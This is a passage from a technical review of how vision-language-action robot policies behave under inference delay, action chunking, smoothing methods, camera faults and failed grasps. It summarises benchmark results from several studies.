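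Delay depends heavily on where the policy runs. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for π0 at 50 commands a second. The delay is 3.2 ms, less than one control step, with a data-center graphics card next to the robot. It is 273 ms, or 13 steps, with a distant cloud server reached over 4G. A policy that moves the robot smoothly in the laboratory may therefore make it twitch in a building with a poor connection.

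### Jumps from bins and recordings

A discrete action head also produces small jumps. If a joint's absolute commands span 5 radians and are divided into 512 bins, neighboring bins are about 0.01 radian apart. To turn at 0.1 rad/s, the joint should advance 0.002 radian every 20 ms, so the target stays still for about five of these intervals and then moves by a whole bin. The servo smooths much of this fine tremor, and delta commands reduce it because they span a smaller range, which makes the bins narrower.

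Picking a distant bin is more serious, since an error of ten bins moves the target by 0.1 radian. The usual training loss does little to prevent such errors in particular, because it penalizes a wrong bin at the far end of the range no more than one next to the correct bin.

Jumps can also come from the demonstrations. *Smoother demos v1.1* (2026), an entry in a small project's notebook, describes a script that generated training data in simulation. The script commanded the final angle of each movement in a single step, and the largest step was 293 degrees. The simulated servos smoothed the arm's actual motion, but the data set recorded the commands, so a policy trained on it would learn to reproduce the jumps.

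The developer then capped each joint's change at 10 degrees per step. The program placed the object correctly in 58.3% of 120 episodes, compared with 59.2% before the cap. A 6-degree cap reduced this to 40.0%, because recovery movements became so slow that episodes ran out of time. The developer also had to apply the cap relative to the previous command, because applying it relative to the arm's measured position let the servo's lag add up and made the arm extremely slow. The notebook includes no test of whether policies trained on the smoother data twitch less.

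### Averaging and filtering

One remedy is temporal ensembling, in which the controller keeps the most recent chunks and executes the average of their predictions for the current step. This removes most of the jump, but the average of two valid routes may lead straight into an obstacle, as in the earlier bottle example.

Zhan and colleagues found that temporal ensembling reduced jerk at the boundaries from 0.195 to 0.031, the lowest of any method they tried, but task success fell from 94.8% to 82.7%. The policy also had to run at every control step instead of every tenth. In simulated tests by Black and colleagues, temporal ensembling performed poorly even without inference delay, which supports the view that the averages themselves were bad actions.

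A filter on the command stream needs no overlapping chunks, but it adds delay. For example, if the controller averages the last five commands at 20 ms each, a jump of 0.05 radian becomes a ramp over five steps, and the peak acceleration drops from 125 to 25 rad/s². The output also lags by two steps (40 ms), so a joint turning at 0.5 rad/s trails its target by 0.02 radian, which can matter when inserting a plug. The lag affects every command, including sudden corrections that are justified. A filter over 21 commands would make the motion smoother, but the arm would respond 200 ms late.

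Blending an old chunk gradually into a new one has similar drawbacks. Nomura and colleagues note that it makes the commanded path lag and doesn't guarantee that the two chunks meet exactly.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues introduced real-time chunking (RTC), which generates the new chunk as a continuation of the old one instead of averaging the two. The method is like filling in a missing part of an image to match its surroundings. It works with any diffusion or flow-matching policy without retraining.

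On the real robots, each chunk held 50 actions of 20 ms. After the arm had executed at least 25 of them, the controller took an observation and started computing the next chunk. It conservatively estimated the delay as the longest of the last ten. If the estimate was six steps, the arm would execute six more actions from the old chunk before the new one was ready, so the algorithm froze those six at the start of the new chunk. The remaining 19 actions of the old chunk guided the next 19 of the new one, though the policy could depart from them. The final 25 actions were free.

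The guide's influence fades with distance. For an action i between the frozen part and the free part, counting from zero, the weight is

weight = c × (e^c − 1) / (e − 1), where c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

with H the length of the chunk, s the number of actions executed and d the delay. In this example the weight is 1 for the frozen actions, 0.88 just after them and 0.19 halfway through the guided part. Black and colleagues found that freezing alone was often not enough. With a short delay, only a few actions are frozen, and the policy could still switch to another route right after them.

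At each pass of flow matching, RTC estimates the finished chunk and uses these weights to compare it with the old actions. It then works backward through the network to find the change that would bring the two closer. This correction needs a cap, because strong corrections made the chunks diverge when the policy used only five passes. The extra work raised computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

The simulated tests used 12 fast tasks, such as throwing, catching and balancing, in which the robot controls forces and can't simply hold its position while it waits. Black and colleagues added random noise to the actions and tested delays of up to four steps, with 2,048 trials for each setting. RTC coped best with delay and beat bidirectional decoding, which generates many candidate chunks and keeps the one that best fits the old chunk.

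The real tests used a two-armed robot on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. Each combination of task, method and delay had ten trials, for a total of 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. RTC completed more of each task per unit of time than the other methods at every delay, and the difference was statistically significant with 100 or 200 ms of added delay. The added delay did not slow RTC, but it steadily slowed a robot that paused for each chunk. RTC also progressed faster with the pauses excluded, which suggests fewer mistakes and retries.

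Neither version of temporal ensembling could run with the added delay, because both made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop, an automatic halt when a limit is exceeded. One version computed new chunks as often as possible and always had at least two to average, so averaging did not prevent the oscillation. The other executed 25 actions per chunk. The paper's formula, H − s − 2d, gives it 13 steps of each chunk to average without added delay, three with 100 ms and none with 200 ms. Its stops at 200 ms therefore came from abrupt switches between chunks rather than from averaging.

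These stops protected the robot, but they also show how quickly a workable policy can become unusable on the same tasks when only the delay and the way of joining chunks change.

### Successors to real-time chunking

RTC copes with delay by adding computation, which makes the delay longer. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moves this work into training. During training, the policy receives the first few correct actions of a chunk and learns to generate only the rest. The number of given actions varies at random to imitate different delays. On the robot, the policy receives the frozen actions from the old chunk in the same way and needs no correction.

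In simulation, this version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly worse at zero or one. On real robots that built boxes and made espresso, the two versions had about the same success rate and speed, but the new one cut the average delay from 135 to 108 ms. The new version can't use the later actions of the old chunk as a soft guide, and developers must choose the range of delays before training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an open VLA, also continues from actions it has already committed to. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies the training-time version to policies that learn by trial and error, and adds a fast step that adjusts the chosen actions to the latest observation.

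Other researchers kept the correction at run time but reduced its overhead. Zhan and colleagues pull the new chunk toward the old one with a simple formula that doesn't require working backward through the network. This reduced jerk at the boundaries by 28% and added only 1% overhead to generating a chunk. RTC reduced jerk by more than half but added 22% overhead. Both kept the success rate at about 95%. *Leap-VLA* uses a similar shortcut, partly because working backward through the network prevents developers from compiling the model to run faster.

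These methods make the new chunk fit the old one, but the new chunk is still based on an out-of-date observation. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. With absolute commands, this is the last target the arm will receive before the switch. The policy gets this future position together with the current camera image. It needs extra training to use the position, because VLAs tend to rely on the image and neglect the joint readings. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the future observation. It found that both RTC and VLASH still produced jerky motion.

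*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mismatch. While the policy computes a new chunk, the robot executes actions based on an older image, so it is not in the state that the new chunk assumes, even if the old and new chunks join smoothly. The paper's method trains the policy to handle this mismatch.

Agouzoul compared four methods using the same code and the same base policies. One, A2C2, adds a small network that corrects every action using the latest observation. On fast simulated tasks with a delay of eight steps, A2C2 solved more than 90% of cases, while switching chunks without correction solved fewer than 40%. On simulated tabletop tasks, the original RTC was best without delay, at about 75%, but fell to about 20% at a delay of 20 steps, while A2C2 fell from about 70% to 58%. VLASH also held up well, but in the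 tabletop tests it received the true future positions, which a real robot would not have.

The Motubrain Team tested several methods on real hardware. The table gives average scores out of 100, each from only five trials.

| Method | Picking from a conveyor | Fitting a block into a slot | Putting food in a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for each chunk | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Switch without blending | 20 | 40 | 44 |
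| Blend finished chunks | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Blend during generation | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Training-time RTC | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Blending during generation made the motion very smooth but did worst at the slot, where precision matters most. Pausing did well except when the objects moved. The original RTC scored only 30 on the conveyor, partly because its extra computing lengthened the delay. RTC also failed to keep the new chunk close to the old one during the delay.

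This conflicts with the results of Black and colleagues. The share of the chunk lost to delay was about a third in both cases (8 of 24 actions here and 16 of 50 in their hardest test), so it does not explain the difference. But the delay in seconds was more than twice as long here, and the robots and models also differed. The original RTC's performance on one robot is therefore a weak predictor of its performance on another. The training-time version did well both here and in the box-building and espresso tests.

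Continuity has a price when the scene changes. If an obstacle suddenly appears, the new chunk should depart from the old one, and the Motubrain Team warns that tying them together then does harm. Asynchronous execution doesn't guarantee a quick reaction either. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate the average reaction time as

pausing for each chunk: 1.5 × inference time + 0.5 × execution time

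computing while moving: inference time + 0.5 × execution time

With 100 ms of inference and 500 ms of execution per chunk, computing while moving cuts the robot's average reaction time by only 50 ms, from 400 to 350 ms, and the worst case is still 600 ms. The paper's method finishes the first actions of a chunk in a single pass and sends them to the robot while it refines the rest.

### Rapid switching in reinforcement-learned controllers

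A controller trained by reinforcement learning can twitch even if it doesn't use chunks. For example, a walking robot may choose a new action at every time step and be rewarded for speed and balance. If the reward doesn't penalize changes in the command, a controller that flips a joint's target between +0.1 and −0.1 radian may score as well as one that holds it at zero, because the simulated joint hardly has time to move between flips. On a real robot, the motor has to reverse its torque at every flip.

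The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes between steps. Other methods add a smoothness term to the training loss. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes smoothness over time, where consecutive actions should be similar, from smoothness over states, where similar states should lead to similar actions. To choose which states to compare, CAPS adds random noise to the current state, L2C2 picks a point between the current state and the next one, and the paper's own method, ASAP, uses states that the robot could actually have reached.

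These ideas are related to Lipschitz continuity. A policy π is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that, for any two observations,

|π(first observation) − π(second observation)| ≤ L × |first observation − second observation|

If the policy's Lipschitz constant L is 2 and sensor noise changes the observation by 0.005, the command changes by at most 0.01. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that calculating L exactly for a network is computationally intractable in general, so training methods approximate it.

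Developers of humanoid robots use this approach widely. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) explains that earlier humanoid studies applied it mainly to reduce oscillation. *DAMP* (2026), a walking controller, penalizes

average of |∇ₛ log π(a | s)|²

which measures how strongly a small change in the state s alters the probability of the chosen action a. The penalty encourages smoothness without guaranteeing it. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) builds the limit into the network instead, by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input.

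How well the penalty works is less clear. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) compared it with several alternatives on three types of motion. On two of them, policies with the Lipschitz penalty were less smooth than policies with no penalty, scoring 0.0040 against 0.0031 and 0.195 against 0.148 (lower is smoother). Penalizing the sensitivity of the actions directly gave scores of 0.0014 and 0.042, but made an ordinary network slow to train. A heavy penalty on action changes could also produce smooth motion, but it needed tuning for each task, and even a moderate one slowed learning, especially for a backflip. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but it shows that a Lipschitz penalty does not ensure smooth commands.

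Even a strict Lipschitz limit only restricts how much the command can change for a given change in the observation, so if the observation jumps, the command can jump too. The limit also doesn't prevent the disagreement between chunks described above, which can arise even if the observation stays the same.

### Smooth policies that stall

An arm that doesn't move has no jerk, so a smoothness score can't distinguish a careful policy from a stuck one. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, call this failure policy idling and define it as the joints changing by less than a small threshold for longer than a set time. Idling occurred in 84.9% of failed episodes on nine simulated two-armed tasks, and in 90% on a real task in which a three-fingered hand inserts a connector.

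A policy could idle because it switches rapidly between conflicting actions that cancel out, or because it repeats the same useless action. Chen and colleagues found that the predicted actions varied about a sixth as much in idle states as elsewhere, which suggests the policy was repeating itself. In the simulated tasks, it had probably learned the operators' pauses before difficult steps, such as grasping a glass. But the policy for the real connector task learned from a simulated expert that never paused, so Chen and colleagues suspect differences between simulation and reality, or details too small for the policy to distinguish.

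Chen and colleagues removed pauses from the data by deleting very small actions, and they also executed longer stretches of each chunk. Only 3.5% of failures then included idling, but overall performance often got worse, probably because the small actions also contained the precise movements needed for the hardest part of the task.

A better remedy was for the controller to nudge the arm whenever it idled, briefly replacing the policy's command with a target partway back toward the arm's starting position. This raised success by 4.4 percentage points on average in simulation and by 15 to 35 points on the real connector task, with 20 trials per method. The small gain in simulation means that either the nudge often fails to free the arm or some of the idling begins only after the attempt has failed.

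Friction can cause a similar deadlock. If the target is 0.001 radian from the joint's position and the stiffness is 100 Nm per radian, the servo applies 0.1 Nm, which may be too little to start the joint moving. The next observation is then almost identical, and the policy may issue the same tiny command again. Li, Cong and colleagues (2026) observed this on a small real arm in *STEP*. When successive chunks are nearly the same, their controller adds random noise to the starting point from which the policy generates the next chunk. This cut the average episode length by 59%. A little noise was enough in simulation, but the real arm needed more to overcome static friction in its joints.

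## Wrong or violent motion after a camera or sensor fault

Smoothing methods make successive commands consistent with each other, but they can't correct commands based on a wrong image. A cable can come loose, a hand can cover the lens, or the camera software can keep delivering the last frame it received. The policy keeps issuing commands in all these cases, and the servo follows them.

### How far the command moves when the image changes

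The effect of a wrong image depends on the policy's sensitivity, which is how far the action moves for each unit of change in the observation. The Lipschitz inequality in the previous section sets one limit on this ratio for all observations. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* also gives a local version, which allows a different limit around each observation o:

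|π(o′) − π(o)| ≤ L(o) × |o′ − o| for every o′ close to o

A single limit on how strongly a policy can react to a change in its input, applied in all situations, can rule out the best policy. For example, a robot should react strongly when a plug is 1 mm out of line with its socket, but hardly at all to a 1 mm shift while moving the plug across an empty table.

When a policy is highly sensitive to its input, ordinary sensor noise is enough to make the arm jitter. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) warns that in the worst case this jitter can break the robot or its surroundings.

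*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimates a policy's local sensitivity in the 100 states where the right action is most ambiguous. In each state, the procedure executes 64 slightly disturbed versions of the expert's action, measures how far the policy's next action is from the expert's original one, and divides this distance by the size of the disturbance. The robot can reach every state tested this way, so the estimate covers small natural changes but not camera faults.

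Sensitivity also differs between cameras. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) shifted the target by 3 cm in only one camera's image. When the hand was less than 6 cm from the target, changing the wrist image typically moved π0.5's command 87% of the way to the shifted target, while changing the image of the whole scene moved it only 3%. At 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% and 38%.

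A limit on sensitivity gives little protection against a black frame, because a black frame changes the image so much. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every pixel in a normal image is 0.5, and noise changes each pixel by 0.01. A black frame then changes each pixel by 0.5, fifty times as much as the noise does. If the limit keeps noise from moving a joint's target by more than 0.01 radian, it still allows a black frame to move the target by as much as 0.5 radian, or about 29 degrees.

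### Why clean training leaves the response open

The behavior-cloning loss adds up errors only over recorded observations. If no recording contains a black frame, two policies can have the same loss even if one would respond to a black frame by holding still and the other by closing its gripper and driving the arm downward.

The policy also has no input that marks an image as invalid, and Li and colleagues' formal definition of an observation includes no such marker. The network therefore computes an action from a black frame, whose values are all zero, or a frozen frame, which was correct a moment ago, as it would from any other image.

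A faulty input can be missing, outdated or misleading. A black frame contains no information about the scene. A frozen frame shows the scene as it was while the robot and objects keep moving. A misleading image is current but suggests something false, as when a mirror shows a second cup or glare hides the edge of a table.

### Black and frozen cameras in simulation

Suh and colleagues compared the effects of black and frozen camera frames on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, an open VLA from Nvidia, in simulated LIBERO tasks. Each policy received images from a fixed scene camera and from a wrist camera that moved with the gripper. One camera failed, either at the start of the episode or shortly after the gripper had closed, and stayed faulty until the end while the other kept working. They trained each policy with and without proprioception, and the results below are for the versions with it unless stated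 otherwise.

Every fault present from the start of an episode sharply reduced success. Across 450 episodes per condition, π0.5's success rate fell from 93.1% to 28.9% with a black scene camera and to 13.1% with a black wrist camera. It fell to 5.8% with a frozen scene camera and to 3.6% with a frozen wrist camera. GR00T's success rate fell from 98.7% to 51.6% with a black scene camera, 12.2% with a black wrist camera, 9.3% with a frozen scene camera and 0% with a frozen wrist camera.

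The robot's motion differed much more than the success rates did. The next table covers one set of ten tasks, with 150 episodes per condition. An episode counts as too fast if any joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit even once. It counts as high-force if the contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps (a quarter of a second).

| Policy | Fault from the start | Success | Too fast | High force |
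|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 95.3% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Scene camera black | 23.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 85.3% | 36.7% |
| π0.5 | Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| GR00T | None | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GR00T | Scene camera black | 44.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GR00T | Scene camera frozen | 7.3% | 60.0% | 16.0% |
| GR00T | Wrist camera black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
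| GR00T | Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 82.0% | 28.0% |

When GR00T's wrist camera was faulty, the policy exceeded a joint speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with a black image and 82.0% with a frozen one. One of two monitored joints came within a 5% margin of the end of its travel, where a real arm may halt abruptly or hit its mechanical stop, in 20.7% of episodes with the black image and 81.3% with the frozen one. Failed episodes last longer, which leaves more time for such events, but this can't explain the gap because almost all episodes failed in both conditions.

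Frozen images also led to more collisions than black ones. When the wrist camera's image was frozen, π0.5 touched objects other than the target in 19.5% of steps and displaced one in 42.7% of episodes. When it was black, the figures were 1.4% and 5.3%.

When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, GR00T exceeded a speed limit in 26.7% of episodes, compared with none when the camera went black. This difference took time to develop and was only 3.3 percentage points in the first 50 steps (2.5 seconds) after the fault.

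### Why a frozen image is worse

Suppose a gripper is 100 mm from a cup, and at each step the policy commands a movement of 10% of the distance shown by its camera. If the camera works, the commands are 10 mm, 9 mm, 8.1 mm and so on, and after 20 steps the gripper is about 12 mm from the cup. If the camera image freezes at the start, the distance it shows stays at 100 mm, so every command is 10 mm. The gripper reaches the cup after ten steps, and after 30 it is 200 mm past the cup or pushing against whatever is in the way.

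The commands in the experiment followed this pattern. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with the direction in a normal run of the same episode. Their score is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. With a frozen wrist camera, the median score was at least 0.99 in the first 20 steps and between −0.10 and 0.07 in steps 50 to 79. With a black wrist camera, it fell only from about 0.98 to about 0.75.

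A persistent push in an outdated direction fits the data better than larger commands as an explanation for the difference. With a wrist-camera fault, π0.5's average movement command was nearly the same when the image was black (0.67) as when it was frozen (0.65), in the same units.

In another experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers replaced the network's internal representation of the frozen image with an average over normal training images. This removed the outdated scene without supplying a current one. For π0.5 without proprioception and with a frozen scene camera, the share of steps in which a joint moved too fast fell from 3.98% to 0.03%.

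A policy may keep acting when all its cameras freeze. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze both of π0's cameras in 2,000 simulated episodes, and the policy failed in 96.95% of them. In a test with monitoring software that could detect the freeze but not stop the robot, the arm executed an average of 259 more actions after detection.

### Dropped objects and the value of joint readings

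A black wrist camera causes more drops than a frozen one. If the camera freezes after the gripper has closed, its last image may show an object between the fingers, and the right response to that image is to keep the gripper closed. A black frame removes this cue. Suh and colleagues found that black frames made the policies switch more often between opening and closing commands.

A drop here means that the gripper lifted an object, both fingers lost contact with it, and it then fell more than 5 cm within a tenth of a second. The table shows the share of episodes with a drop when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed.

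| Wrist camera | π0.5 with proprioception | π0.5 without | GR00T with proprioception | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Black | 4.0% | 28.7% | 6.7% | 42.7% |
| Frozen | 2.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

The effects of black and frozen frames differ clearly only in policies without proprioception. In policies with it, the gaps are 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, too small to rule out chance. For scene-camera faults, the order reversed in the policies with proprioception. π0.5 dropped objects in 5.3% of episodes with a frozen image and 2.0% with a black one, while GR00T dropped them in 4.7% with a frozen image and 2.7% with a black one.

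Proprioceptive readings include the gripper's finger positions, so they can partly replace a view of the hand, but relying on them heavily can mislead a policy when a grasp fails. They also help keep the arm under control. When the wrist camera's image was black from the start, GR00T exceeded a speed limit in 3.3% of episodes with proprioception and 18.0% without it.

Joint readings can't show where an object is. When Suh and colleagues hid only the objects from the wrist image, success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and 0% for GR00T, with or without proprioception. The scene camera still showed every object, but the policies did not use that view.

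### Trials on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a WidowX, a small research arm, which had to put a block into a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, with the fault present from the start. The policy succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when it was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Without proprioception, it also failed every trial with a scene-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something other than the block, which never happened with working cameras.

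In the simulation, frozen images brought joints closer to their limits than black images did, but the real arm did not show this pattern consistently. When the wrist camera was black, proprioception kept joints farther from their limits. In a typical trial, the closest any joint came was 0.167 radian with proprioception and 0.007 radian without it.

The type of command may explain why the results differ. LIBERO's standard commands are deltas, so an arm that receives the same command at every step keeps moving. The WidowX received absolute joint targets, so an arm that receives the same command repeatedly reaches the target and stops. Its controller also capped the size of each step and kept every target at least one degree inside the arm's limits. Suh and colleagues did not test these differences separately, and ten trials per condition are too few to show how often a real arm would move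 violently.

### Current images that mislead

In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five policies on eight simulated tasks. They placed one or two upright mirrors beside the workspace, or gave the tabletop a mirror finish. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of attempts. With mirrors, success fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, depending on the policy.

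An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues tested two of the policies with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In some cases, a policy succeeded with the panel and without either object, but failed with the mirror. The arm touched neither the mirror nor the panel in 50% to 88% of these cases, depending on the policy and the number of mirrors, so collisions can't account for all the harm.

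Some robots appeared to reach for the reflection. In failures where the arm touched both the mirrors and the panels, one policy's arm spent 1.85 times as much of the run against the mirrors as against the panels, and the other's spent 6.83 times as much. These figures come from only six and seven pairs of runs. On the mirrored tabletop, a policy called VPP2 closed its gripper on nothing and lifted it in 95.6% of episodes. It never did this on the normal table.

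GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that moved the robot by calling motion tools, had the smallest drop in success rate. But with two mirrors it touched at least one in 85% of episodes, so a high success rate did not mean it avoided contact. On a real Franka arm, π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of 40 trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright one and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop.

Two cameras can also contradict each other. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs camera images during a task, altered one camera's image so that the target appeared in a different place. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2% to 52.5%. In a pick-and-place task on a real Franka arm, π0.5 went from ten successes in ten trials to three when the target was hidden from the scene camera but not from the wrist camera.

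### Glitches of a few frames

A loose connector may corrupt only a few camera frames. A corrupted frame matters only if the policy uses it as an observation, but it then affects every action the robot executes from the resulting chunk. In the simulations by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 executed five actions per chunk, or 250 ms of motion. At 30 camera frames a second, the policy would use only one frame in seven or eight. Most single-frame glitches would therefore have no effect, and the rest would affect the arm's motion for 250 ms. Methods that make each chunk continue the previous one might prolong the effect.

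*LIBERO-VPro* tested six policies with temporary black or noisy images. Success fell by 12.5 to 29.1 percentage points, compared with 62.5 to 81.9 points when one camera delivered delayed, frozen or replayed images. Bad frames did little harm during the grasp, but more while the arm reached for an object, carried it or prepared to put it down.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) introduces camera failures and disturbed frame streams partway through a task. It found a similarly moderate effect on π0.5, whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 86.6%.

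Short delays can do more damage if they persist. Yu and colleagues kept both camera images three frames behind the joint readings, and π0's success rate fell from 92.6% to 76.2%. In the real-robot trials of *LIBERO-VPro*, the scene image lagged by one planning cycle. π0.5 succeeded in two of ten pick-and-place trials, but still succeeded in all ten trials of a shorter task that only required moving a box.

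There is little evidence on brief glitches. These benchmarks measured task success but not joint speed, contact force or drops, so a robot that lurched and then recovered would count as a success. Research on deliberate attacks adds little. According to *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), most such tests either keep the disturbance in view for the whole episode or measure the robot's actions only while it is present, so few examine what the robot does afterward.

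### Training on faulty images

*RobustVLA* (2025) applies the sensitivity penalty from the previous section while refining a VLA with reinforcement learning. The penalty limits how strongly the policy responds to small changes in its training images, so it has little effect on what the policy does when the image goes black.

A more direct remedy is to train the policy on the fault. Suh and colleagues blacked out one camera's image in 20% of π0.5's training samples and kept the target actions the same. They also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. When an image was entirely black or exactly repeated the previous one, the software replaced its embedding (the list of numbers the network converts the image into) with the average embedding of normal training images. The table shows success before and after each remedy. In the tests of blackout training, the camera that failed was the same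 one that had been blacked out in training.

| Fault from the start | Blackout training | Embedding replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 22.0% → 94.0% | 22.7% → 64.7% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% → 53.0% | 6.0% → 68.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 20.7% → 73.3% | 23.3% → 24.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% → 30.0% | 0% → 26.0% |

Blackout training helps mainly with the specific fault used in training. Training with a black scene camera did not help when the wrist camera went black. On the same ten tasks, GR00T trained with a black wrist camera succeeded in 93.3% of episodes when that camera was black and in none when it was frozen.

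Higher success did not always make the motion safer. With a frozen scene camera, blackout training cut the share of episodes in which π0.5 displaced another object from 25.3% to 6.0%. For π0.5 without proprioception and with a frozen wrist camera, training reduced the share of steps with excessive joint speed from 2.93% to 0.39% but raised the share with unintended contact from 5.91% to 9.98%, and the policy still failed every episode.

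Embedding replacement has a similar drawback. When the scene camera was black, replacement nearly tripled π0.5's success rate but doubled the share of episodes with a displaced object, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black frame makes the policy move less, and that replacement restores the movement but not the view. When the wrist camera went black around the time of the grasp, replacement cut the success rate from 76.7% to 50.7%.

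Suh and colleagues also tried to make the network ignore the faulty camera without retraining it. Blocking its access to a frozen scene image raised the success rate from 1.3% to 47.3% in one version of π0.5, but two other versions showed no comparable gain. Blocking a frozen wrist image never helped. When the scene camera was black, making the network give more weight to its joint readings reduced the success rate, from 24.7% to 0% at the strongest setting.

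Another approach is to give the policy a signal it lacks, a flag that marks each image as current or outdated. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 with this flag on data that included some outdated images. With the wrist camera frozen, this policy succeeded in 5 of 50 episodes, while one trained on the same kind of data without the flag succeeded in 1 of 50. The difference could be due to chance.

In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had better results with cameras that stop delivering frames altogether. During training, they marked the missing camera with a flag and excluded its image from the computation. On the robot, their system can also predict the missing view for a while, but it stops using the prediction when checks suggest it has become unreliable.

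Jiang and colleagues tested the method on simulated kitchen tasks, counting only scenes that the policy had solved with all its cameras. In pick-and-place tasks where the wrist camera failed 30% of the way through, an older version of GR00T solved 42.3% of these scenes, up from 16.3% without the method. When both scene cameras failed, the share rose from 16.5% to 62.2%. π0.5's success rate rose from 23.9% to 57.4% when the scene cameras failed, but fell from 5.9% to 2.7% when the wrist camera failed. They measured success but not contact, force or joint speed, so their results do not show whether the robots that still failed moved any more safely.

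## Continuing a grasp after the object has slipped

Even when all its sensors work, a policy can act as if a step had succeeded when it failed. For example, a gripper may close beside a bowl, or the bowl may slip out on the way to a plate, but the arm still moves to the plate and opens the gripper there. Those movements would have been correct if the gripper were still holding the bowl.

Missing a grasp and moving on with an empty gripper are separate errors. A grasp usually misses because the fingers close slightly off the object, which is a problem of precision. In the second error, the policy fails to check the outcome and commands the next movement even though that movement makes sense only if the gripper holds something. Frequent misses mostly lose time if the robot always goes back for the object, but if it never goes back, even rare misses will eventually lead it to carry out the rest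 of a task without the object.

Most failure counts record only the missed grasp, not what the robot did next. In the two-armed household tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues classified 180 failures and attributed 32% to errors just before or during the grasp. They labeled each failure by its earliest error, so the count does not distinguish robots that missed a sponge and tried again from robots that continued to the pot with an empty gripper.

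*ReViP* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a closely related failure called false completion, in which the policy behaves as if it had finished while the camera images show that the goal is unmet. VLAs usually have no output for declaring a task done, so *ReViP* treats the policy as having declared it done when its actions stop changing significantly. The paper also uses the term for a robot that moves on to the next stage too early, as in the empty trip.

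### From the slip to the first response

Suppose a policy predicts one-second chunks and the arm finishes each one before pausing for the next. The arm is carrying a cup, which starts to slip 50 ms after a chunk begins. *F2F-AP* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured response delays in a real system. Camera images arrived about 125 ms late, the policy took about 200 ms to compute a chunk, and the low-level controller added up to 50 ms. The table compares such a robot with a human hand, using reaction times from Zhang and Deng.

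| Time | Robot | Human hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts a chunk computed from an image of the held cup | Holds the cup |
| 50 ms | Cup starts to slip | Cup starts to slip |
| 124 ms | Continues the chunk | Reflex tightens the grip |
| 200 ms | Continues the chunk | Earliest deliberate reaction |
| 1,000 ms | Ends the chunk; the newest image shows the scene at 875 ms | |
| 1,200 ms | Next chunk is ready | |
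| 1,250 ms | Arm starts to respond | |

The robot responds 1.2 seconds after the slip, about 16 times as long as the 74 ms a human hand takes. An object in free fall drops less than 3 cm in 74 ms but 20 cm in about 200 ms, so a person can often save the cup, while the robot responds too late and has to go back for it.

As in the earlier reaction-time calculation, computing the next chunk while the arm moves does not guarantee a quicker response. If the cup slipped just after the camera took the image for that chunk, the arm would not respond for almost 1.4 seconds.

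A policy that executes each chunk of actions without new observations responds late to a slip, but this delay can't explain why an arm keeps moving with an empty gripper through several chunks when the policy gets a new image before each one. Starting a test after the slip removes the delay, because the policy's first image already shows that the object has slipped.

### Recovery from a policy's own failures

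Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, built such a test from failures that policies had produced themselves. They ran several policies on 130 simulated tasks and used a vision-language model, with human checks, to find the moment at which each failed run went wrong. The simulator can restore the positions of the robot and objects at that point. This gave 2,178 scenarios, which they sorted into four levels:

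- Level 1: the scene has hardly changed, and the robot only needs to repeat the action.
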